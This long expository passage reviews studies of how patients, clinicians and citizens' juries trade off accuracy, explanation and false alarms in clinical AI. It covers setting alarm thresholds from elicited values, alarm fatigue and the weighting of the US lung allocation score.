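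Accuracy is also often too coarse a criterion for this purpose. In the smartwatch study, a single performance criterion combined how often the app detects the condition in people who have it and how often it correctly clears people who don't, so the answers can't show how many false alarms a patient would accept to avoid a missed case. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked about this trade-off in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered, 46.5 per cent preferred an AI that misses almost no diagnosis but often gives a false alarm, 36.3 per cent preferred one that almost never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses a diagnosis, and 17.2 per cent wanted the two errors to be about equally common. Patients leaned towards catching disease, but the survey didn't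 put numbers on "often" and "sometimes", so the result doesn't show how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a missed diagnosis.

### Surveys that put responsibility and explanation first

The best-known exception to the review's main finding is a Danish study, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues surveyed 1,027 adults using a choice-based conjoint design, which works in the same way as a DCE. Each person answered 12 questions, choosing one of three AI systems or "none of these". The coefficients show how much each level raised or lowered a system's appeal.

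| Criterion | Levels, best to worst | Coefficients | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | doctor; AI system | 1.900; −1.900 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | as good as a doctor's; not as good; none | 1.106; −0.270; −0.836 | 27.3% |
| Tested for discrimination | yes; no | 0.602; −0.602 | 14.8% |
| Performance | much better than a doctor; somewhat better; equal | 0.267; 0.052; −0.319 | 6.6% |
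| Type of decision | diagnosis; treatment | 0.123; −0.123 | 3.0% |
| Diseases covered | less severe only; all | 0.060; −0.060 | 1.5% |

The shares match each criterion's highest coefficient divided by the total of those coefficients. Shares are usually calculated from the difference between the coefficients for a criterion's best and worst levels, which gives 48, 25, 15 and 7 per cent for the top four criteria, in the same order. With either method, performance has less than a third of the weight of explanation.

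In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave an adapted version of the questionnaire to 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again came first, at 31.5 per cent, followed by explanation at 27.7 per cent and testing for discrimination at 15.9 per cent. Performance got about 9 per cent.

Responsibility seems to matter much less in Singapore than in Denmark, but some of that gap is probably due to how the two studies calculated the shares. Toh and colleagues compared subgroups' shares statistically, which requires a separate share for each respondent. Calculated this way, a criterion gets some weight from everyone who cares about it, whichever level they prefer. The Danish calculation cancels out opposite preferences before working out the shares, which leaves more of the total for criteria on which people agree. Only the rankings,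 not the percentages, can therefore be compared between the two studies.

Performance mattered much more to American respondents. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each adult saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the probability that people would choose it.

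| Feature | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | no clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | no information about the data | 11.9 |
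| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration | not approved | 11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a prominent hospital group | not certified | 11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | not certified | 7.8 |

Respondents also saw some systems trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men. They liked these no less than systems whose training data were not described. Perhaps they assumed that undisclosed data were just as biased, or did not see how biased data would affect their own diagnosis.

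In Australia, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 people eligible for screening how AI should be used. The AI could assist both radiologists, replace one of them, decide which scans the specialists needed to see, or work alone. In the model of their responses, the coefficients for the most and least preferred of these roles differed by 1.15. The difference was 0.84 for ownership, which ranged from the Australian health department to a foreign company that profits from the AI, and about 0.55 for accuracy, which ranged from better than 75 per cent of radiologists to better than all of them.

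The 2026 review lists this study among those in which effectiveness came first, but in these figures the AI's role ranks first and accuracy third. According to the review, effectiveness came first in a second Australian study of breast screening, a survey of 2,063 people by Woode and colleagues.

Pearce and colleagues also expressed these preferences as changes in waiting time. On average, respondents would accept AI in place of one radiologist if their results came 10 days sooner. They would accept AI working alone only if results came 39 days sooner, which is impossible because the current wait is 14 days. But respondents were deeply divided, and a statistical model split the sample into 40 per cent who cared most about accuracy, 42 per cent who strongly opposed AI replacing the radiologists, and 18 per cent who cared above all about who owned the AI and how it was used.

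Across these surveys, most people want a human involved. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 72.9 per cent of patients wanted doctors and AI to diagnose together, with the doctor deciding, and only 4.4 per cent wanted the AI to diagnose alone. The surveys differ on whether people would give up accuracy to get an explanation.

### Two juries that chose accuracy

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of two five-day citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. In a citizens' jury, a small group of members of the public hears evidence, deliberates and votes. The organisers chose 36 jurors who roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid them £500 each.

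The jurors considered three automated systems. System A explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. Each juror voted on which system to use in four settings.

| Setting | A: full explanation, below expert | B: partial explanation, equal to expert | C: no explanation, above expert |
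|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a more accurate system would save lives after a stroke and waste fewer kidneys. One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In the other two settings, an explanation could help a rejected applicant improve before applying again or show an offender what to change. Jurors also worried more about bias in the data on applicants and offenders, and thought explanations would help people find it.

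Several surveys of patients, by contrast, found that they put explainability ahead of accuracy. Busch and colleagues asked patients to choose between an explainable AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not follow, and 70.2 per cent chose the explainable one. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a conjoint study in dermatology by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which explanation had a relative importance of 26.6 per cent and diagnostic accuracy 20.6 per cent. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5 against 16.0 per cent.

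### What explains the conflict?

The options that researchers offered explain a large part of the difference between the Danish survey and the jury results. In the survey, the AI was always at least as good as a doctor, because Ploug and colleagues expected hospitals to reject anything worse. They acknowledge that this probably lowered the weight respondents gave to performance. Jurors, by contrast, could not vote for a fully explainable system that matched a human expert, because the only one offered was worse.

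The Danish coefficients allow a rough comparison of the jurors' options. A system like the jurors' C, much more accurate than a doctor but with no explanation, scores 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. A system like B, as accurate as a doctor but less explainable, scores −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589. A Dane with average coefficients would therefore be almost indifferent between them. A system that equals a doctor in both accuracy and explanation scores 0.787, and the same person would choose C over it only about 20 per cent of the time. The Danes' strong preference for explanation therefore depends heavily on the option of a system that explains itself as well as a doctor does, which the jurors were not offered.

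The Danish figures still predict that about half the jurors would choose C for stroke, but 31 of the 36 did. The levels also match only loosely. "Not as explainable as a doctor's" may sound worse than a list of the factors that mattered, and the Danish survey gave no numbers for "much better".

In the American results, whether performance outranks a clinician's presence depends on the lowest performance level in the survey. Over the full range, performance is worth 32.5 points and a clinician's presence 18.4. If the survey had started at the level of a general practitioner, and the other answers had stayed the same, performance would have been worth 32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points, less than the clinician's presence.

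The review's table of criteria shows a similar pattern. It lists ten studies that offered respondents both effectiveness and explanation, and effectiveness came first in eight of them. The exceptions are the Danish and Singaporean surveys, which used the same levels.

Leaving out a criterion can also change the result, because respondents fill the gap with their own assumptions. In *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* (2024), Jagemann, Wensing and colleagues asked Germans to choose between a doctor and an AI at different prices and waiting times, but did not say how accurate either was. Someone who chose the doctor may have wanted human contact or may have assumed that the doctor would miss fewer cancers. In a South African study by Zheng and colleagues, explanation came first out of eight criteria, but effectiveness was not on the list. Such omissions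 make studies hard to compare, but they don't account for the conflict between the Danes and the jurors, because both groups could weigh accuracy against explanation.

People readily call explanation important when they do not have to give anything up for it. In a survey of 170 doctors by Diprose and colleagues, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, but nobody had to give up accuracy for it. American experiments by Nussberger and colleagues, summarised by Toh and colleagues, asked about explanation both with and without a loss of accuracy. Participants rated explanation as more important when the stakes were high, as in medical care, but when they had to sacrifice accuracy to get it, they put accuracy first in the same high-stakes decisions.

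When patients in 43 countries had to choose between accuracy and explanation, most chose explanation. But they didn't know how much accuracy they were giving up, and a patient who reads that the explainable system already has "a high degree of accuracy" may imagine a loss of one diagnosis in a thousand. Hekler and Buettner describe a survey by Benda and colleagues that did specify accuracy levels. In that survey, 57.8 per cent of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplained AI that was more than 98 per cent accurate, and 76.6 per cent were uncomfortable with one that was 90 per cent accurate. Discomfort is not the same as refusal, however. To measure the trade-off, researchers have to make people choose and tell them how much accuracy they would lose.

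Deliberation may explain some of the remaining gap, since the jurors heard witnesses and argued with each other for days, while survey respondents answered alone. But van der Veer and colleagues report no vote on the four settings from before the jurors heard the evidence, so nobody can tell how many changed their minds. Deliberation does not always push people towards accuracy, since the same jurors put more emphasis on explanation in criminal justice. People can also choose accuracy without deliberating, as the participants in Nussberger's experiments did in a survey.

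The choice of witnesses may have mattered more. In the medical settings, jurors heard from people close to the patients, including someone waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other settings, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. One juror justified a vote by citing evidence that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant might have given equally memorable evidence for accuracy or explanation. The contrast between medicine and the other settings is therefore less certain than the preference for accuracy within medicine.

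**Country and date.** The surveys in Denmark and Singapore found the same top three criteria, although the countries differ in many ways and one survey took place before the arrival of ChatGPT and the other after it. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, the share choosing explanation ranged from 62.8 per cent in Asia to 80.8 per cent in South America. It was 80.3 per cent in North America, where Nussberger's participants put accuracy first. Country may change the size of a majority, but the form of the question seems to decide whether explanation or accuracy gets the majority. Date explains even less, since Ploug and colleagues held the focus groups for their survey in September 2019, seven months after the juries met.

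Some apparent disagreement may come from people answering carelessly or struggling with the questions. The logit model behind most discrete choice experiments has a scale factor, λ, which multiplies every coefficient and is larger the more consistently people choose. Analysts can estimate only the product of λ and the coefficients. Suppose two groups both value a clinician's presence twice as much as regulatory approval, with coefficients of 1.0 and 0.5. If λ is 1 in the careful group and 0.3 in the careless one, the careless group's estimates will be 0.30 and 0.15. If two visits differ only in whether a clinician is present, 73 per cent of the careful group will choose the visit with the clinician, but only 57 per cent of the careless group will. An analyst might conclude that the careless group values clinicians less, although both groups would accept the same trade-offs.

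Economists call such differences in consistency "scale heterogeneity". According to the 2026 review, only one of the 28 experiments examined it. The problem is most serious when researchers compare the coefficients of different groups or pool groups that want different things, because consistent respondents then have more influence on the result. Within a single group, λ shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Carelessness therefore cannot explain why respondents in Denmark valued explanation so much more than performance.

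There are reasons to be cautious about the Australian screening study's results. Pearce and colleagues included a question in which one option was clearly better, and 9 per cent of respondents chose the other. Random answers would be wrong half the time, so we would expect this result if about 18 per cent had guessed. When the same question appeared twice, 26 per cent changed their answer, though some may have been nearly indifferent between the options. In the smallest of the three groups, the coefficient for foreign ownership is −19.4, about 25 times as large as in the group most opposed to AI, and higher accuracy appears to make a system less attractive. It is more likely that the model fitted these 140 or so people badly than that they wanted a less accurate AI.

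With only 36 jurors, chance could also affect the votes. If the jurors had voted independently, 31 out of 36 would be consistent with between about 71 and 94 per cent support in the wider population, still a clear majority. But jurors who deliberate together influence each other, so the real uncertainty is greater. For job applicants, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. The two juries agreed much more closely on the medical settings.

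### Do people act on what they say?

All of these choices were hypothetical. People may say they would refuse an AI and then accept it when they need a diagnosis, or the reverse. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Ploug and colleagues note that their survey was hypothetical in two ways, since respondents did not face a real choice and Danish hospitals did not yet use AI in the way the scenarios described.

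The 2026 review cites evidence that DCEs in general have correctly predicted more than 93 per cent of real choices. No such figure exists for AI in health care because none of the 27 studies compared what people said with what they did. The general result may not carry over to AI, because most respondents have never knowingly received a diagnosis from one and so can't draw on experience as they could when choosing a familiar treatment.

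The closest thing to a check is a breast screening study in which Pearce and colleagues used their model to predict how many previously screened women would still attend. Replacing one radiologist with AI, instead of letting both radiologists use it, reduced predicted attendance by 5.3 per cent. Introducing AI when it was better than only 62 per cent of radiologists, instead of waiting until it was better than all of them, reduced predicted attendance by 21.9 per cent. The second figure is an extrapolation, because every AI described in the survey was better than at least 75 per cent of radiologists.

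Pearce and colleagues point out that real trials of AI in breast screening have had low dropout. This suggests that the survey exaggerates how many women would stay away. A woman can refuse in a survey with one click, but in practice she would have to give up a screening she values. The comparison is still weak, because women who distrust AI may never have joined the trials, and the women who did join were not choosing between the options in the survey.

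A doctor's advice may also matter more in practice than the features listed in a survey. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, randomly varied eight details of a medical story and collected 2,675 responses. According to Bracic and colleagues, people were substantially more likely to choose the AI if the story said it was accurate or if their primary care doctor nudged them towards it. This choice was hypothetical too, but if real patients respond in the same way, a doctor's advice could make attendance differ from what a survey predicts.

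A screening programme could test whether women's survey answers match their choices by first asking whether they would prefer two radiologists or a faster result from one radiologist with AI, then offering some of them that choice. Clinicians would be easier to study because hospital software often records which alerts they open and which they dismiss. Researchers could compare the number of false alarms that staff say they would tolerate with the number at which they stop responding.

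## Can elicited weights set the alarm threshold of a clinical AI?

Some clinical software alerts staff when a patient's risk of deterioration passes a threshold. The choice of threshold implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional case caught. In principle, a survey could ask people how many false alarms they would accept, and the threshold could be set directly from their answers.

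### From an exchange rate to a threshold

Suppose the software gives a patient a risk p of deteriorating. If she is about to deteriorate, an alarm brings a benefit B, because staff treat her sooner. If she isn't, the alarm does harm H, because a nurse loses time and the patient may have needless tests. The hospital should raise the alarm when the expected benefit, p·B, is at least as large as the expected harm, (1 − p)·H. The two are equal at the threshold t, so

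t/(1 − t) = H/B

If one catch is worth nine false alarms, H/B is 1/9 and the threshold t is 10 per cent. Of the two panels that weighted the triage software, one valued a catch at 72 false alarms and the other at 50, which gives thresholds of 1.4 and 2.0 per cent.

Statisticians use the same ratio to score a tool on real patients. Net benefit counts the true alarms and subtracts the false ones at their exchange rate:

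net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients. The table applies the formula to invented results for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate. The last two columns give the net benefit per 1,000 patients for two wards with different values.

| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | One catch worth 9 false alarms | One catch worth 4 false alarms |
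|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 10% risk | 40 | 160 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Alarm at 20% risk | 27 | 63 | 20.0 | 11.3 |
| Alarm for everyone | 50 | 950 | −55.6 | −187.5 |
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first ward should choose the 10 per cent setting. The second would gain nothing from that setting, because the harm of the 160 false alarms exactly cancels the benefit of the 40 catches, so it should choose 20 per cent.

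At the 10 per cent threshold, staff get four false alarms for each true one. The ratio is nine to one only among patients whose risk is right at the threshold, and most patients who trigger an alarm are at higher risk. A nurse who says she would accept nine false alarms for each true one may be thinking of the average over a shift. A threshold that produced that average would be well below 10 per cent, so the interviewer has to make clear whether the question is about the average or about patients right at the threshold.

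A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) draws one for ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Doctors can use the estimate to help choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds between 5 and 40 per cent. At 5 per cent they would accept 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer, and at 40 per cent they would accept 1.5.

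Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, a 10 per cent threshold gave 414 true positives and 164 false positives. The net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. ADNEX did better than both default policies at every threshold the clinicians had suggested, so a hospital could adopt it without resolving their disagreement over the threshold. The hospital would still need to resolve that disagreement to decide which women should have advanced surgery.

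### How many false alarms is a missed case worth?

The simplest way to elicit a threshold is to ask for it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a hypothetical doctor who would order a biopsy at a 99 per cent risk of cancer but not at 1 per cent, then moves the two figures closer together until she is unsure. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* has doctors rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret each kind of error. Ratings of 90 for failing to treat and 10 for treating needlessly give a threshold of 10 per cent. However, whole-number ratings cannot express a ratio above 100 to 1.

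Most of the surveys that measure the rate concern cancer screening. Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two CT scans of the bowel (*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 2013). The enhanced scan caught 95 per cent of cancers instead of 85 per cent, which meant one more cancer per 5,000 people screened. It also produced more false positives, with the number rising in steps to 4,250. A second set of questions concerned polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

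*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrete choice experiment with two British samples totalling 1,018 people. In each question, participants chose between two screening programmes for an unnamed cancer and no screening. The table converts the results of both studies into thresholds. The rates for the British public are calculated from the published relative importances.

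| Study | Respondents | False positives per case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues, cancer | Patients | 4,250 | 0.02% |
| | Professionals | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Boone and colleagues, polyps | Patients | 22 | 4.3% |
| | Professionals | 6 | 14.3% |
| Dennison and colleagues, cancer | Public, healthcare network | 9 | 9.5% |
| | Public, general panel | 12 | 7.5% |

The rates for a missed cancer differ by a factor of more than 400, which is too much to explain by the difference between bowel cancer and an unspecified cancer. The design of the questions probably explains much of the gap. In the CT study, 4,250 was the highest number offered, and 38 per cent of patients refused to trade at all, even after the interviewer reminded them of the harms. Only 6 per cent of professionals refused.

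Patients also seem to have paid more attention to the ten-point gain in accuracy than to the number of people it would help. They would let specificity, the share of healthy people whom the scan correctly clears, fall by 85 points to find one more cancer and by 55 points to find 125 more people with polyps. Taken literally, these answers make finding one cancer worth as much as finding about 190 people with polyps. The polyp rates also appear to count false positives among all 5,000 people screened. Only the 3,750 people without polyps can have a false positive, and counting only them would lower the rates to about 17 and 5.

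The British rates have the opposite weakness. The options ranged up to 500 false positives and 50 missed cancers per 1,000 people, and respondents gave the two ranges similar importance. Someone who ignored the numbers and disliked both errors equally would have produced a rate of 500/50, or 10 false positives per missed cancer, almost exactly the survey's result.

The survey also listed deaths separately, and respondents gave one death the same weight as about 130 to 155 false positives. If one missed cancer in five led to a death that screening would have prevented, the full rate would rise to between 35 and 43 false positives per missed cancer, and the threshold would fall below 3 per cent. The averages also hide a split among respondents. About two-thirds favoured screening so strongly that the model predicts most of them would accept it even if it had harms and no benefits, while only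 about a quarter clearly traded benefits against harms.

Surveys about AI rarely ask how people would trade misses against false alarms. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a 2022 poll in which 44 staff of a Danish radiology department would accept errors in 6.8 per cent of AI readings and 11.3 per cent of human ones. The poll did not distinguish misses from false alarms. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *User-Oriented Requirements for Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Sepsis* describes a planned choice experiment with physicians, mainly about what information the software should show and how it should fit into their work.

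A measured rate would be useful, because AI products offer very different trade-offs. According to *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, raising the alarm score of one mammogram reader from 3 to 9 cut false positives from 71.8 to 10.8 per cent and raised missed cancers from 0.02 to 0.12 per cent. If both figures are shares of all examinations, the higher score spares about 610 women a false positive for each additional missed cancer. Boone and colleagues cite an earlier study in which women would accept 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer. That rate narrowly favours the higher score. But the uncertainty in the miss rate alone means the number spared per additional miss could be anywhere from about 250 to 1,500, so the hospital would need better accuracy data as well as a better survey.

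### Who chooses the threshold now?

Developers often supply a default alarm threshold. The medical records company Epic sells a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100, and Epic says 731 American hospitals were using it in August 2025. According to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommended an alarm score of 25 for a first evaluation. Each health system then chooses its own. Because the score is not a probability, a hospital that considers catching one case of sepsis worth nine false alarms can't just set the threshold at 10. It has to find the score at which one patient in ten develops sepsis.

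A default alarm threshold can contain a value judgement that nobody would defend. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside alert system whose developers discovered that their threshold of 0.72 had no derivation. On a calibrated score, that threshold implies that a false alarm is 2.6 times as bad as a missed deterioration, and the system caught only 12.9 per cent of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. The developers replaced it with 0.153, which maximises a statistical measure called F1 and implies a rate of 5.5 false alarms per catch. The new threshold is more sensible, but it still comes from a formula rather than from anyone's values.

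Hospitals that choose their own threshold may also use a formula. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes the PREDICT programme, in which clinicians see a table showing the number of alerts, the share that are true and the share of cases caught at several thresholds. One option maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this index implicitly sets the threshold at the condition's prevalence. Using the index therefore means accepting 32 false alarms per case caught for a condition that affects 3 per cent of patients, and one for a condition that affects half of them, regardless of how dangerous the condition is.

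In other cases, staffing decides the threshold. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* favoured few false alarms over catching every patient, because few people were available to check the alerts. Researchers who test models often just assume a rate. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) uses a rate of 5 in three studies and 10 in a fourth, on deaths in hospital, and presents its recommendations as examples of how conclusions depend on that choice.

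Official approval doesn't establish that patients would accept the trade-off between missed cancers and false positives. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a review of software that reads tissue slides, reports a strong emphasis on avoiding missed cancers and says that many products with the CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union, produce substantial numbers of false positives. Professional bodies sometimes set their own limits. For AI that reads images from a swallowed camera, *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* says the false positive rate should not be significantly above that of expert readers.

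Language models that give medical advice behave as if they had a threshold, though none is visible. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a triage decision. They then calculated the exchange rate that best explained each model's decisions. The rates varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning.

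Yamin and colleagues used cases from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In that study, the service caught 48 per cent of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10 per cent of the other patients to hospital. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in the weights rather than in medical knowledge. The weights aren't the whole explanation, since the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities would allow at the same false alarm rate, and the service's exact configuration is not public.

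A hospital could put an elicited rate directly into such a prompt, but it would have to check that the model follows it. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated rates closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and some smaller models without reasoning hardly adjusted.

### Wrong risks and different hospitals

The threshold rule works only if the predicted risks are accurate near the threshold. In the ovarian data, 23 per cent more women had cancer than ADNEX predicted. If catching one cancer is worth nine false positives, the rule sets the threshold at 10 per cent, but in these data a threshold of 6 per cent had the lowest expected loss. A hospital that had elicited its clinicians' values perfectly and set the threshold at 10 per cent would have missed cancers that those clinicians wanted to catch.

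Staff can test for this with simple counts. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a tool is better than no alarms if the share of true cases among flagged patients is above t, and better than an alarm for everyone if the share among unflagged patients is below t. In the invented ward, 20 per cent of flagged patients and 1.25 per cent of the others deteriorate, so the 10 per cent setting passes both tests.

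Most of the language models that Yamin and colleagues tested ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. To address this, Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital's clinicians review a sample of local cases and state the exchange rate they want. A computer then finds the cut-off that best achieves it. The hospital has to repeat this process when its patients or the software change.

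Copying a cut-off from another hospital is risky even if both hospitals hold the same values. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied Epic's model at four American health systems, where sepsis incidence ranged from 2.2 to 7.1 per cent. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alarm score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At that sensitivity, Michigan had nearly seven false alarms per true one and Oregon Health & Science University had fewer than three. Hospitals with the same sensitivity target can therefore face different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms.

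### Alarms that staff ignore

The formula assigns the same harm to every false alarm. In practice, the twentieth false alarm of a shift does more harm than the first, because staff who have heard too many start to ignore true alarms as well, which is called alarm fatigue. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites reviews in which intensive care nurses find alarms excessive and lose trust in the monitoring systems.

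Alarm fatigue can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose the nurses in the invented ward act on 90 per cent of alarms at the 20 per cent setting, but only 60 per cent at the 10 per cent setting, which produces more than twice as many alarms. They then respond to 24 deteriorating patients at either setting, so the lower threshold adds 97 false alarms and no benefit. A survey on how many false alarms catching a deteriorating patient is worth can't reveal this, because its results apply only if somebody responds to the alarms.

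Surveys also need to define what counts as one false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for each true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they assessed the model's predictions hour by hour. Muting further alarms for eight hours after each one reduces their number, but it made the model's predictions hardly better than chance. The researchers think early false alarms muted later alarms, when sepsis was closer.

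One alternative is to start from the number of alerts staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that a clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit tolerates two alerts a day, and at least one in three must be useful. With 120 risk scores a day, the software can raise an alarm for at most 1.7 per cent of them. A budget protects the nurses' attention, but it fixes the number of alarms regardless of how many patients are in danger. On a day when five patients deteriorate, a system strictly limited to two alerts would miss at least three of them.

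*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older case of the compromise between false alarms and missed cases. Clinicians in the emergency department had stopped supporting an earlier alert because it raised too many false alarms. The department chose a cut-off for the next alert that was meant to avoid alarm fatigue, and the alert caught 76 per cent of cases instead of the planned 80.

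Staff also have good reasons to dismiss some true alarms. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* often bypassed alerts about patients whom they were already evaluating for sepsis. The net benefit formula counts such an alarm as a true positive, although it does not help the patient. The benefit B should therefore be the average gain per true alarm, including alarms that tell staff what they already know. This average is smaller than the value of finding a case.

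### Patients who share a threshold

*Clinical Decisions Using AI Must Consider Patient Values* (2022) argues that built-in thresholds are ethically problematic because patients differ in how they regard false alarms and missed cases. When a doctor and a patient decide together, the software can show the risk and leave the threshold to them. In the prostate cancer model in *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, raising the biopsy threshold from 25 to 30 per cent avoided 21 more biopsies but missed 6 additional significant cancers, or one for every 2.5 unnecessary biopsies avoided. The lower threshold therefore suits a man who would accept three unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, but not one who would accept only two.

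A ward alarm is different because the nurse who answers it leaves other patients waiting. Suppose a patient thinks one catch is worth 100 false alarms, counting only the disturbance to herself. This gives a threshold of 1 per cent. If the nurse's lost time does four times as much harm to other patients as the disturbance does to this patient, each false alarm does five times as much harm in total. A catch is then worth only 20 false alarms, and the threshold rises to 4.8 per cent. Patients can say how many disturbances a catch is worth to them, but the hospital has to measure the harm from lost nursing time on its own wards.

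## What happened when elicited weights ran an organ allocation score?

In the United States, elicited weights help determine who gets a donated lung. Since March 2023, a computer has ranked waiting patients by a composite score each time lungs become available. A committee chose the weights based partly on a public exercise using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which people compare criteria in pairs. The score is a published formula, not machine learning, and its two predictions of how long a patient will survive also come from published equations.

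The organ allocation score is still the closest precedent for weights in clinical AI. Like triage software, it automatically applies fixed weights to people competing for something scarce. It has been in use long enough for people to find a serious mistake in it and fight over changing it.

### How the lung score works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for sharing organs, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Its earlier rules for lungs sorted patients into 36 classes, starting with those at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for OPTN's board, point out that a very sick patient 251 miles away could not overtake a much less urgent one at 249 miles. (All miles here are nautical miles,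 of 1.85 km each.)

The Lung Composite Allocation Score replaced these boundaries with a weighted sum out of 100 points. The table shows the weights that took effect in 2023.

| Criterion | Weight | Who gets the most points |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | patients likely to die soonest without a transplant |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | patients likely to live longest in the five years after a transplant |
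| Candidate biology | 15% | patients whose blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors (5% each) |
| Patient access | 25% | patients under 18 (20%) and people who have donated an organ themselves (5%) |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | patients at hospitals close to the donor |

Each criterion also has a value function, which OPTN calls a rating scale. For survival on the waiting list, the formula is

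points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24

where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. A patient who will probably survive the whole year gets no points, one with half a year gets 4.2, and one with a tenth of a year gets 17.8. The committee chose a steep curve because a patient with four days left loses a quarter of her remaining chance of an offer with each day that passes, whereas a patient with 100 days loses 1 per cent. For survival after a transplant it used a straight line, so that every extra day of life counts the same.

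### How the committee chose the weights

Researchers first used revealed preference analysis to calculate which weights would come closest to reproducing the old rules. For lungs from adult donors, proximity had 81 per cent of the weight, as a side effect of the rules' distance boundaries. Medical priority had 10 per cent, blood type 5 per cent and age 4 per cent.

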